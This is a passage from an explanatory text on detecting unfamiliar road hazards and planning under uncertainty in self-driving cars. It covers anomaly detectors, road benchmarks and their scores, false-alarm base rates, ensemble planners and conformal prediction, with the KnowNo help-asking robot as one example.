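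Other detectors use features, the list of numbers a network computes from an image before it scores the classes. Engineers record the average and spread of these features for each known class, and the detector measures how far a new object's features are from the nearest class. The Mahalanobis distance measures this in units of the spread. Suppose two unrelated features both average 10 for cars, with a typical spread of 1 for the first and 5 for the second. An object with features of 10 and 15 is one unit away from "car", while an object with 15 and 10 is five units away and therefore much more unusual for a car.

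*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) replaces the distance with a learned estimate of how common each combination of features is. The features come from DINOv3, a large vision model trained on unlabeled images. SAFe flags parts of the image whose features are rare in ordinary street scenes.

A reconstruction detector uses a network trained on ordinary roads to compress an image and redraw it. If the network redraws a sofa as bare asphalt, the difference between the two images marks the sofa. The method misses the sofa if the network redraws it well, and raises a false alarm if the network blurs ordinary leaves. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) report in *LARAD* that leading methods have moved away from reconstruction because it takes too much computing.

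Engineers can also train a network with sample outliers, such as animals or furniture pasted into street scenes. The network learns to assign low confidence to them, for example by giving every known class the same probability. This works best when the samples resemble what the car later encounters. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice. In another test, training with outliers cut a network's accuracy on altered images of known classes by over 10%, so a car trained this way might recognise fewer pedestrians in fog.

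Mask-based detectors work with regions instead of separate pixels. A segmentation network proposes many regions and gives each one a probability for every class. A pixel's score for "road" is the sum of the "road" probabilities of all the regions, each weighted by how strongly the region covers that pixel. *RbA* (2022), short for "rejected by all", flags pixels that no known class claims. Its anomaly score is

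−[tanh(q₁) + tanh(q₂) + …],

where q₁, q₂ and so on are the pixel's class scores, and tanh is a function that keeps any one score from counting for more than 1. A pixel with 0.95 for "road" and nothing else gets −0.74. A pixel on a sofa with 0.10 for "road" and 0.05 for "car" gets −0.15, which is higher and so more anomalous.

Open-vocabulary detectors use a vision-language model such as CLIP, which was trained on captioned images to map pictures and phrases into the same feature space. The detector compares each region with phrases such as "road" and "car" and flags regions that match none of them. Engineers can add phrases for hazards, such as "mattress", without retraining the model, but only for hazards they have thought of.

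### The road benchmarks

Researchers compare detectors on image datasets in which people have marked the anomalous pixels. The dataset sizes below come from Nekrasov and colleagues, and the count of 26 types comes from the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025).

| Benchmark | Anomalies | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 42 types of object placed on streets | 1,068 images |
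| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | taken from Lost and Found | 275 images |
| Fishyscapes Static | objects pasted into street photographs | 1,000 images |
| StreetHazards | objects in two simulated towns | 1,500 images |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 26 types, anywhere in photographs from the web | 100 images |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | mostly small objects placed on roads | 382 images |
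| STU | objects on roads, recorded with lidar and eight cameras | 8,022 scans |

Most detectors learn what is normal from Cityscapes, which has 2,975 training photographs of streets, labelled with 19 classes. The anomaly track of *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) counts any object of a previously unseen kind as an anomaly.

Average precision measures how well a detector ranks anomalous pixels above normal ones. Suppose a detector ranks an image's six pixels from strangest to most ordinary as anomaly, normal, anomaly, normal, normal, anomaly. Precision at any point in the ranking is the share of pixels up to and including that point that are anomalies. At the three anomalies it is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average 72%. A random ranking's average precision is about equal to the share of all pixels that are anomalous, which is often well under 1%.

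The other common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, where lower is better. The tester lowers the threshold until the detector flags 95% of the anomalous pixels, then calculates the share of normal pixels it also flags.

### Scores from 2022 to 2026

Scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan have risen greatly. PEBAL, a detector from 2022, scored poorly on both tracks. The 2026 results below have the highest average precision in the comparisons by Mu and colleagues and by Delić and colleagues.

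| Track | Detector | Average precision | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | PEBAL, 2022 | 49.1% | 40.8% |
| Anomaly | LARAD, 2026 | 96.6% | 2.5% |
| Obstacle | PEBAL, 2022 | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| Obstacle | SAFe, 2026 | 95.5% | 0.04% |

Detectors may have little room left to improve on the anomaly track. UNO, a 2024 detector, already had an average precision of 96.3% and slightly fewer false positives than LARAD. Small gaps between detectors also mean little, because the two comparisons give different scores for some of the same methods. Delić and colleagues give RbA 95.1% on the obstacle track, while Mu and colleagues give it 91.8%, perhaps because they used different versions.

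High scores on these 100 or 382 images do not carry over well. Delić and colleagues also tested Cityscapes-trained detectors on ISSU, a newer and larger benchmark. On ISSU's "temporal" test set, UNO's average precision was 37.2%, and it flagged 92.4% of normal pixels when set to catch 95% of anomalous ones. At the same detection rate, SAFe flagged 20.4% of normal pixels, but its average precision was 28.7%. Training on ISSU's own images raised SAFe's average precision to 54.2% but did not help UNO. SAFe's improvement suggests that part of the problem was unfamiliar ordinary streets.

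### Small, distant and badly lit objects

A detector can score well on pixels and still miss many objects. Suppose a test set contains a nearby sofa that covers 50,000 pixels and 20 distant bricks that cover 100 pixels each. A detector that finds the whole sofa and none of the bricks detects 96% of the anomalous pixels.

*OoDIS* (2024) labels each object separately in the SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes images, so that methods can be tested on finding individual objects. SAFe's average precision on the obstacle track falls from 95.5% to 66.7% when it has to find each object with an outline that overlaps the true one by at least half. On a stricter measure of the outline, it falls to 41.7%. Some of the drop comes from imprecise outlines, which matter less for driving than missed obstacles.

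LARAD also has trouble with small objects. Its average precision on Fishyscapes Lost and Found is 77.8%, which Mu and colleagues attribute to its reliance on the layout of the scene, since layout provides little information about a small, isolated obstacle. Vision-language models have helped on this benchmark. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) raised an older detector's average precision from 46.0% to 69.5%. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reached 75.0% without additional training, using text prompts for unfamiliar objects.

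Lidar gives exact distances, but few laser pulses hit a small object. In STU, an anomaly has fewer than 50 points on average, in a scan of about 100,000. Nekrasov and colleagues adapted five standard methods to these scans. The best, an ensemble of three networks, had an average precision of 5.2% and wrongly flagged 58% of normal points when set to detect 95% of anomalous ones. RbA had an average precision of 0.8% and flagged every normal point at the same setting. The networks also often labelled large anomalies confidently as pedestrians or vehicles. In one scan, the software labelled a chair in the road as a vehicle. These were first attempts on a new benchmark, so they don't show the limit of what lidar can do.

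There is less evidence on performance at night and in rain. Only 85 of the 412 images in the obstacle track, counting the 30 for validation, show darkness or bad weather. Both 2026 comparisons report a single score for the whole track, so a detector could do badly at night without this showing in the published score.

The best detectors can also be too slow. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, and a car at 45 mph travels about 155 metres in that time. Three-quarters of the delay comes from a second large model, SAM3, which refines the outlines. LARAD skips this step and runs as a single model.

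### Thousands of false alarms for each real one

Benchmarks contain far more anomalies than ordinary driving does. Suppose one camera frame in 100,000 shows a real anomaly, and a detector catches 95% of anomalies but also raises a false alarm on 5% of normal frames. It would raise about 5,000 false alarms for every real one. At ten frames a second, 100,000 frames cover less than three hours of driving, and the detector would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

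The assumed rate is not extreme. *UniUGP* (2025) reports that the rare events in Waymo's public collection of driving recordings make up less than 0.003% of daily driving, or 3 in 100,000. Many of these events involve familiar objects.

Catching more real anomalies would hardly help, because a detector that caught all of them would still raise about 5,000 false alarms for each one. For half its alarms to be real, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one frame in 100,000, which is 5,000 times lower. Software that detects network intrusions has the same problem. Stefan Axelsson pointed out in 2000 that it needs a very low false-alarm rate because intrusions are rare. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most such systems still raised false alarms on roughly one normal event in a hundred.

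The problem is worse for detectors that score every point. *ReinSeg* (2026) evaluates on 1,960 of STU's lidar scans, which contain 193,879,969 points, 87,499 of them anomalous. A detector that caught 95% of the anomalous points and wrongly flagged 1% of the normal ones would flag about 83,000 anomalous points and 1.9 million normal ones, or about 23 false alarms for each correct detection. Researchers placed nearly all these objects on the road, so real roads have far fewer.

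### Using the road, the track and the car's path

Many false alarms come from places where a strange object does not matter. In *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?*, Shoeb, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that many of their system's false alarms came from pavements, where the software had misjudged the edge of the road. Their system keeps only detections on the road, then uses a small second model to discard likely false alarms based on features such as their shape and position.

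They measured the results with an F1 score, which falls with both missed objects and false alarms. On two sets of real videos and one simulated set, they also tried the system without the second model and with a perfect outline of the road:

| Videos | Full system | No second model | Perfect road outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, SOS | 53.6 | 19.7 | 68.9 |
| Real, WOS | 48.5 | 28.3 | 73.9 |
| Simulated, CWL | 60.2 | 23.0 | 63.9 |

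Both steps clearly help, although F1 scores do not translate into false alarms per hour.

SAFe uses text prompts for a similar purpose. SAM3 finds areas that match "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" or "sky", and SAFe gives those areas the lowest anomaly score in the image. When Delić and colleagues added this step to an older detector, PixOOD, its false-positive rate at 95% detection fell from 25.1% to 14.9% on one benchmark and from 13.0% to 5.2% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. But the same step raised SAFe's own rate on Fishyscapes Lost and Found from 6.7% to 11.0%, probably because SAM3 included some small obstacles in the area it labelled "road", so the detector needed a much lower threshold to reach 95% detection.

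Tracking objects over time removes false alarms that appear only briefly. *Track Any Anomalous Object* (2025), a study of general video, relies on false detections appearing sporadically while real objects persist. Shoeb and colleagues discard anything they cannot track for ten frames. If false alarms were independent, with a 5% chance in each frame, ten in a row would happen about once in 10 trillion tries. In practice they are not independent, because a shadow or an oddly patched piece of road looks strange in every frame. If one false alarm in a hundred persists, tracking would cut 5,000 false alarms to 50. Shoeb and colleagues did not measure how many their filter removed. At ten frames a second, the filter also takes a second to confirm an object, during which a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres.

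A car can also ignore anomalies that do not affect its plans. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a method that raises an alarm only when other road users' movements make the car's planned path score unusually poorly compared with what the car had predicted. A cyclist who swerves on the far side of a barrier would not trigger the alarm. The method can set a strong limit on either false alarms or missed failures, but not both. In one test, the version designed to miss at most 5% of failures missed more than that.

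False alarms are better counted as events than as frames, since one strange shadow can cause ten alarms in a row. If each false alarm lasts ten frames, the 5,000 alarms in the example are 500 events, or one every 20 seconds. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts events, and compares monitors at rates from one false alarm every two minutes to two a minute. Real use might require about one an hour, but the 50 minutes of test driving are too short to measure that. By the arithmetic RAND used for road deaths, a monitor would have to run for three hours without a false alarm to show at 95% confidence that its rate is below one an hour.

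### When unfamiliarity cannot be learned

More training data may not solve the problem, because a developer has data only on familiar objects. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extends work first published in 2022. It derives a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable, and proves that in some settings no learning method can succeed.

A detector can't reliably tell unfamiliar objects from familiar ones when their measurements overlap. Suppose it measures only length, and its training data consists of cars between 4 and 5 metres long. Some horse-drawn carriages are 4.5 metres long. If the detector accepts everything of that length as familiar, it misses those carriages, and if it flags everything of that length, it raises false alarms on cars. The better choice depends on how common such carriages are, which more recordings of cars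 would not reveal.

Fang and colleagues add that the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker requirement, non-uniform learnability. Roughly, a problem is uniformly learnable if one fixed amount of data is enough for every case it covers, and non-uniformly learnable if the amount needed may vary from case to case.

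This is a good answer to the claim that detection is hopeless, but it is less reassuring for a car company, because developers cannot tell how much data is enough unless they know which case applies.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues make the more practical objection that a detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, which confidence scores and feature distances don't do. Confidence scores measure the network's uncertainty about which known class to choose, and feature distances measure how unusual the network's internal description of the input is. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence if the aeroplane has the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

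They tested this with a small network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified about 95% of images from those classes correctly, but its training had never required it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When they showed it images of dogs, its features for them overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. In pairs of one dog image and one familiar image, the Mahalanobis distance picked out the dog 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

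A network can also have low confidence on familiar images. A photograph of two known objects has more than one correct label, so low confidence in any single label is appropriate. Confidence scores could hardly distinguish such photographs from images of unknown classes.

The objection also applies to ensembles and related methods. As a network trains on more familiar data, its estimated uncertainty falls for all inputs, including objects absent from that data. In an experiment with three classes, detection based on epistemic uncertainty got worse as Li and colleagues added training images.

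Even a perfect model of familiar data can misjudge which objects are more likely to be unfamiliar. Suppose a measurement averages 0 for familiar objects and 2 for unfamiliar ones, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Readings of −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar objects, so a detector based on rarity treats them the same. But a reading of 2 is about 7 times as common among unfamiliar objects as among familiar ones, while a reading of −2 is about 400 times as common among familiar objects. Ranking the readings correctly requires comparing the two groups, but the detector has no data on unfamiliar objects.

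One reply is that newer detectors do not rely on features from a classifier trained on only a few classes. DINOv3 learned from varied images without labels, so its features are more likely to keep whatever distinguishes a dog from a cat. Delić and colleagues compared two ways of training the same type of network. Its features gave an average precision of 68.7% with DINOv3's training and 51.9% with ordinary training on labelled photographs. Li and colleagues accept that large-scale training helps, but when they tested DINOv3's predecessor, they still found unfamiliar images that its features could not separate from familiar ones.

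A stronger reply is that a car looking for debris does not have to recognise every kind of unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues concede that an "anything else" class can work if its members share some structure, though they consider this unrealistic for driving. Objects lying on a road do share some structure, because they interrupt a fairly uniform surface. SAFe's results fit this explanation. With the same training images, SAFe's average precision on ISSU's temporal set was 85.8% for obstacles on the road and 28.7% for anomalies in general.

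### Odd pixels and odd meanings

A detector for unfamiliar objects may miss a dangerous combination of familiar ones. For example, if a flatbed truck ahead of a self-driving car has a stop sign strapped to its back, the detector may flag neither the truck nor the sign, but a car that obeys the sign will stop in moving traffic. The detector may also flag something harmless, such as a chalk drawing on the road, because its pixels are unusual even though the car can safely drive over it.

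Scoring the whole scene may not help. If the sign covers 40 by 40 pixels of a 2-million-pixel image, it makes up 0.08% of the image and hardly changes an average over the scene. The features of the whole image will probably still resemble those of other scenes with trucks and signs.

Mu and colleagues argue that most detectors look for unusual textures and therefore overlook familiar objects in the wrong place, such as a traffic cone standing dangerously in the lane rather than at the roadside. They cut ordinary background objects out of Cityscapes images, placed them on the road, and removed implausible results by hand. They then trained their detector, LARAD, on more than 6,000 of the remaining images. Because the objects' textures were familiar, LARAD had to learn from their position.

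This teaches only one kind of misplacement, an object on the road that belongs beside it. Other unusual scenes don't involve that kind of misplacement. A stop sign on a truck is not lying on the road, and a row of cones in a lane may be where a road crew meant to put it. The pickup towed backwards in Phoenix was where vehicles normally are, and an officer waving cars through a red light is a person at a junction, which is also normal.

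The benchmarks give developers little reason to work on familiar objects whose meaning depends on the scene, such as a stop sign on a truck. Nekrasov and colleagues explicitly leave out unusual situations such as collisions and unexpected behaviour by drivers, and SegmentMeIfYouCan's definition covers only unseen objects. Lowering the threshold of a detector that scores appearance would not solve the problem, because a stop sign on a truck would get nearly the same score as one on a street corner. Some researchers instead ask a language model whether a scene makes sense.

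## Planning with learned uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate makes a car safer only if it changes what the car does. For example, the car can favor a path that would be acceptable even if some of its forecasts were wrong. Planning software can do this by having several networks score each possible path and avoiding any path that one of them scores very badly. It can also measure how far off the car's past forecasts were and keep the car at least that far from where it expects other road users to be.

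### Choosing the path with the best worst score

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) proposes robust imitative planning, in which an ensemble of networks learns from recordings of an expert driver. Each network scores possible paths by how likely the expert would be to take them in the current scene. The planner takes the path whose lowest score across the networks is highest.

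Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a pickup being towed backwards, and three networks score three paths. The scores are natural logarithms of likelihoods, so a path that scores one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely.

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on at full speed | −1 | −2 | −9 | −4 | −9 |
| Move to the left lane | −8 | −1 | −3 | −4 | −8 |
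| Slow down and stay behind | −3 | −4 | −2 | −3 | −4 |

A planner that used only network 1 would carry on, and one that used only network 2 would change lanes. Each of those paths gets a very low score from another network, so the ensemble planner slows down. Averaging the scores gives the same result here, because the scores are logarithms and a single very low one greatly reduces the average.

As with any ensemble, the rule doesn't help when all the networks make the same mistake. If network 3 gave "carry on" a score of −2 instead of −9, the planner would choose that path. The scores also measure how closely a path resembles the expert's driving, not how dangerous it is. If the expert never stopped in the middle of a road, every network may give stopping a low score even when it is the safest choice.

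A real planner has infinitely many paths to choose from. Filos and colleagues' software starts with a rough path and improves its score in small steps. They also tried choosing from 64 fixed paths typical of the expert's driving. This was 20 times faster and worked in familiar scenes, but it was not useful in unfamiliar ones.

### The CARNOVEL tests

Filos and colleagues tested the method on CARNOVEL, a set of tasks they built in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained the networks on demonstrations by CARLA's rule-based autopilot in one simulated town. The 27 test tasks included drives through a busy town, and others with hills, roundabouts or unusual turns, none of which appeared in training. The car attempted each task ten times, and an attempt succeeded if the car reached its destination without a crash or traffic violation.

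| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Busy town | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 47% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best score | 69% | 75% | 51% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 65% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87% | 88% | 63% | 42% |

The three ensemble planners differ only in how they combine the networks' scores. On roundabouts, using the worst score instead of the best raised the success rate from 6% to 42%, so the benefit came from the combining rule and not simply from having more networks. Averaging did about as well as using the worst score, which suggests that the planner does not have to be extremely pessimistic. Even with the better rules, the car still failed on most roundabouts, so it is far from safe. Some of the differences are also uncertain, such as the lead over a single network on unusual turns, which is about the size of the standard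 error.

For each method, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and examined the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. Disagreement among the ensemble's networks helped to predict the crashes, but a single network's own score did not.

In a second version, the car switches to an expert's path when the networks disagree too much about the planner's chosen path, and the networks learn from the expert's path during the drive. On the hardest tasks, the success rate rose with the number of expert demonstrations. The expert was CARLA's autopilot, which responds immediately, but a person would need time to understand the scene. Filos and colleagues warn that networks trained this way can forget what they learned earlier.

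### Newer closed-loop tests

CARNOVEL is a closed-loop test, meaning the software controls the simulated car and its decisions affect the situations it faces next. In more recent closed-loop tests, learned planners still do much worse in unfamiliar situations.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models in CARLA on pairs of routes. The routes in each pair share the same location and traffic, but one contains something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% on the unfamiliar routes.

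The largest drop came on routes that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting because trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road. There, a combined measure of driving quality and success fell by an average of 53.6% for the four models that drove best on familiar routes. One of them, TransFuser++, detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed, and it crashed into the vehicle. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that TransFuser++ can use its softmax confidence when choosing a speed. If that feature was on, it did not prevent the crash.

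A rule-based planner completed 95% of the unfamiliar routes, compared with 97% of the familiar ones. But it had perfect information about the simulated scene, and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new situations. Its result shows that a car could complete nearly all the routes, but it doesn't show that rules handle surprises well.

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested planners trained on recordings from North America and Singapore on 1,182 simulated scenes from four German cities and San Francisco. Overall scores for planners that imitate human drivers fell by up to 76%. CaRL, a planner that learned by trial and error in simulation, was more resilient. In a separate test with random errors in steering and acceleration, its score fell by at most 8%. Practice at recovering from mistakes may therefore help a planner even if it has no explicit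 uncertainty estimate.

Neither benchmark compares the same planner with and without an ensemble, so the results show that the problem persists but not how much robust imitative planning would help.

### Turning past errors into a safety region

Conformal prediction does not need several networks. It uses a forecaster's past errors to draw a region that should contain the truth at a chosen rate. For 90% coverage, it works as follows:

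1. Collect 99 forecasts of where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, using recordings that played no part in training the forecaster.
2. Measure how far each forecast was from the pedestrian's true position.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 1.4 metres.
4. For each new forecast, draw a circle with a radius of 1.4 metres around the predicted position and keep the car's planned path outside it.

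The new forecast will also have an error, still unknown. If the new case resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks in the combined list. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the pedestrian is inside the circle. In general, with k past errors, the software multiplies k + 1 by the desired coverage, rounds up, and takes the past error with that rank.

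The guarantee holds if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The forecaster can be inaccurate, which only makes the circles larger, and its errors need not follow a bell curve. But if the old cases are all from dry days and the new one is from a snowstorm, the guarantee no longer holds.

The 90% is also an average over the possible sets of calibration errors. With one set of 99, the true coverage is typically about 3 percentage points above or below 90%. A developer needs at least 999,999 past errors to get a finite circle at 99.9999% coverage, which allows one miss in a million.

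### Moving among pedestrians

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) used such regions to guide a simulated robot and a simulated car around pedestrians. The planner looks several steps ahead and needs a region for each step. To limit the total chance of failure to 5% over 20 steps, the paper allowed 0.25% per step. With 2,000 past errors, the radius at each step is the fifth-largest error.

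Dividing the risk this way is cautious. In the robot test, the pedestrians stayed inside all their regions in 498 of 500 cases (99.6%), although the target was 95%.

In the car test, four pedestrians crossed a junction in CARLA at random speeds. The car came closer to a pedestrian than the required distance in one of 100 runs, within the target of at most 5%. Lindemann and colleagues calculated the regions for 30 steps, although each run had 60, and used the smallest radius they had found for each look-ahead time. They also let the planner break the distance limit at a penalty when it would otherwise have had no solution. Because of these compromises, the result is good evidence for the practical method but does not directly test the mathematical guarantee.

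The guarantee also assumes that the car's movements do not affect how pedestrians move. On a real street, a pedestrian may start to cross because the car has slowed down. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, point out that a robot that acts on its uncertainty can change the behaviour it is trying to predict, so its past errors are no longer a reliable guide to its future ones. They propose recalibrating repeatedly as the robot's behaviour changes, and give conditions under which this process converges.

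### A robot that asks a person

Conformal prediction can also produce a set of possible actions instead of a circle. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in a system called KnowNo to decide when a robot should ask a person:

1. A language model reads an instruction and a text description of the scene, then writes four possible actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
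2. The model gives each option a confidence.
3. The software keeps every option whose confidence is above a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The researchers set the threshold using 400 earlier scenarios in which they knew the right option. For a target of 85%, they chose a threshold that the right option exceeded in slightly more than 85% of those scenarios. Suppose that threshold is 0.15, and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives them confidences of 0.50 and 0.35, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the model might give that bowl a confidence of 0.95, and the robot would go ahead because no other option was above the threshold.

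Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. A robot arm sorted toy food on a table according to a person's preferences, and a mobile robot picked up and put away objects in an office kitchen.

| | Sorting food | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Chose the right plan | 76% | 87% |
| Completed the task | 74% | 76% |
| Completed the task with no help available | 38% | 51% |
| Asked for help | 58% of steps, 92% of tasks | 67% of tasks |

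The guarantee covers only the robot's choice of plan, not whether it completes the task in the kitchen. It also assumes that the text describes the scene correctly and that the person answers correctly. If the camera software mistakes a metal bowl for a plastic one, the robot may put it in the microwave without asking.

Sorting takes several steps, so a 75% success rate at each step would not be enough for the whole task. KnowNo scores each calibration task by the lowest confidence the model assigned to a correct action at any step, so the resulting threshold covers the whole task.

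When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which had a bias towards certain answer letters, KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks instead of 67%. The weaker model led to more questions rather than more mistakes, which is what a robot's designers should want. Even 67% is a high rate, though the tests were deliberately ambiguous and ordinary housework might require fewer questions. A moving car often cannot wait for an answer the way a household robot can.

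### How 90% coverage can miss every rare scene

The conformal guarantee is an average over all cases, so a car can meet it while failing in every rare one. Suppose the target is 90% and 100 out of 100,000 scenes are rare. If the circles contain the pedestrian in 90.1% of the ordinary scenes and in none of the rare ones, they succeed in about 90,010 scenes, or 90.01%, which meets the target.

This outcome is plausible because of how the method chooses its radius. A set of 99 past errors has about a 9% chance of including at least one from a rare scene. If it does, and the forecast was badly wrong, that error will be among the nine largest. The radius is set by the 90th smallest error, so it is the same whether the largest error is 3 metres or 30.

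Raising the coverage target is of limited help, because even a 99.9% target can be met if every rare scene fails, as long as all the ordinary ones succeed.

### Adjusting the region for new conditions

Several versions of conformal prediction try to correct for cases that differ from the calibration data. Each needs some information about the difference.

A weighted version gives more weight to calibration errors from conditions that will be more common in use than in the calibration data. Suppose that 90 of the 99 errors come from dry weather and range up to 1.4 metres, while the other nine come from rain and range from 2 to 3 metres. The unweighted radius is the 90th smallest error, 1.4 metres. If the developer now wants to use the car in a city where it rains half the time, each rain error should count ten times as much as a dry one. The dry errors then have a total weight of 90, and so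 do the rain errors. A new forecast made in rain adds 10 for its own unknown error, which brings the total to 190. To cover 90% of that total, the radius has to rise to the largest rain error, 3 metres.

The developer has to know, or estimate, how much more common rain will be. Forecasts also have to be about as accurate in the new city's rain as in the old city's. Weighting can't make up for calibration data that includes no forecast errors measured in rain.

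A group-wise version calculates a separate radius for each group, such as dry weather and rain. With nine rain errors, the rule for 90% coverage selects the largest, which is again 3 metres. Nine is the minimum for 90% coverage, and 99% coverage would require 99 errors in every group. The developer has to define the groups in advance, and the car has to recognise which one it is in. A separate group for pickups towed backwards would keep their errors from being averaged with those from ordinary traffic. But if a fleet encounters one every 100 million miles, it has to drive about 900 million miles to record nine. Developers therefore still have to list rare events and record enough examples of each.

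An adaptive version changes the radius as the car drives. For example, the software could increase it by 9 centimetres whenever a pedestrian ends up outside the circle and reduce it by 1 centimetre whenever one stays inside. The radius is then stable only if about one forecast in ten misses, which gives 90% coverage in the long run. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) applies this approach to motion planning, and *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses adaptive regions to restrict a POMDP planner's actions.

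Adaptive methods don't require the developer to know in advance how conditions will change, but the car has to find out soon after each forecast whether it was right. They can help in a rainstorm that lasts an hour, but they are nearly useless for a hazard that appears once. The software cannot check a two-second forecast until two seconds later, which may be too late to brake. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) also object in *When Environments Shift* that adaptive methods guarantee coverage only on average over time, not at each moment.

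They use a robust version instead, which enlarges the region to allow for a limited change in conditions. In the simplest case, if a developer knows that new conditions can increase any error by at most half a metre, the radius rises from 1.4 to 1.9 metres. Rahaman and colleagues accept that nobody can know the limit on this change without prior information, so they estimate it from data.

To keep the extra margin small, their system measures an observable feature of the current conditions, such as traffic density. A generative model then produces artificial forecast errors typical of those conditions, and the planner calculates its regions from these errors. They tested the system in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents, using ten sets of conditions, five of which they had left out when training the generative model. The target was 90% coverage.

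The simulated vehicle often violated its safety limit when it used fixed calibration data and planned only once, at the start. The robust versions maintained 90% coverage and had almost no violations. With the fixed data, frequent replanning also prevented many collisions even when coverage fell below the target, so feedback can make up for some bad forecasts.

The new conditions in this test mostly fell between those in the training data. For conditions without data, Rahaman and colleagues suggest borrowing from the most similar recorded conditions. That is reasonable for traffic slightly denser than before, but there may be no recorded case similar to a pickup towed backwards.

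### Needless braking and standing still

A larger safety region prevents some collisions but can also make a car brake unnecessarily. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared for a harmless shadow. The driver behind is 20 metres back at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react, and then brakes just as hard. The second car hits the first with a speed difference of about 12 metres per second (27 mph). If the first car had slowed at only 2 metres per second squared, the driver behind could easily have avoided the collision.

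False alarms can therefore cancel out the benefit of caution. The detector in the earlier example raises 5,000 false alarms for every real hazard. If one hard stop in 1,000 causes a rear-end crash, a car that brakes hard at every alarm causes about five crashes for each one it prevents. Gentle braking makes this ratio much better, but it may not stop the car in time when a real hazard is close.

A robot can also stop completely because every path seems too risky, which robotics researchers call the freezing robot problem. If two pedestrians stand 4.8 metres apart, circles with a radius of 1.4 metres around each of them leave a 2-metre gap, just enough for a narrow car. If the radius grows to 1.9 metres, the gap shrinks to 1 metre and the car has to wait.

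Lindemann and colleagues encountered this problem at the simulated junction when they tried to plan the full 30 seconds in advance. The regions became so large that no acceptable path existed. Planning only five seconds ahead and replanning every half-second solved most of the problem. In their robot test, replanning also reduced the route's average score, a measure based on the robot's speed where lower is better, from 414 to 367, about 11%. The pedestrians' regions shrink as the predicted moment gets closer, so the robot can take a more direct path.

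In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a planner that assigned a higher probability to a hidden pedestrian had fewer collisions but took longer to pass. Canevaro and colleagues found a similar pattern without deliberately adding hidden pedestrians. In the new cities, the rule-based planner typically made less progress than before but had the fewest collisions of any planner. But their scoring is a poor guide to needless braking because they raised the limit for comfortable braking from about 4 to 6 metres per second squared to suit crowded streets. *Fail2Drive* tests for needless reactions more directly. On some of its routes, a traffic cone stands in the next lane or people stand safely on the pavement, and the car should keep driving normally.

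Better uncertainty estimates can let a robot ask for help less often without making it less safe. Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reaches a set level. They adjusted that level so that both methods chose the right plan equally often. On the sorting task, the simpler method then asked for help in 72% of steps, compared with 58% for KnowNo. At the original level of 75%, it would have asked in 87% of steps.

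However, no estimate can guarantee that a safe path exists. The safety proofs by Lindemann and colleagues and by Rahaman and colleagues both assume that the planner finds an acceptable path at every step. When it finds none, the car needs a separate fallback procedure.

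## Slowing, restricting operation and asking a person

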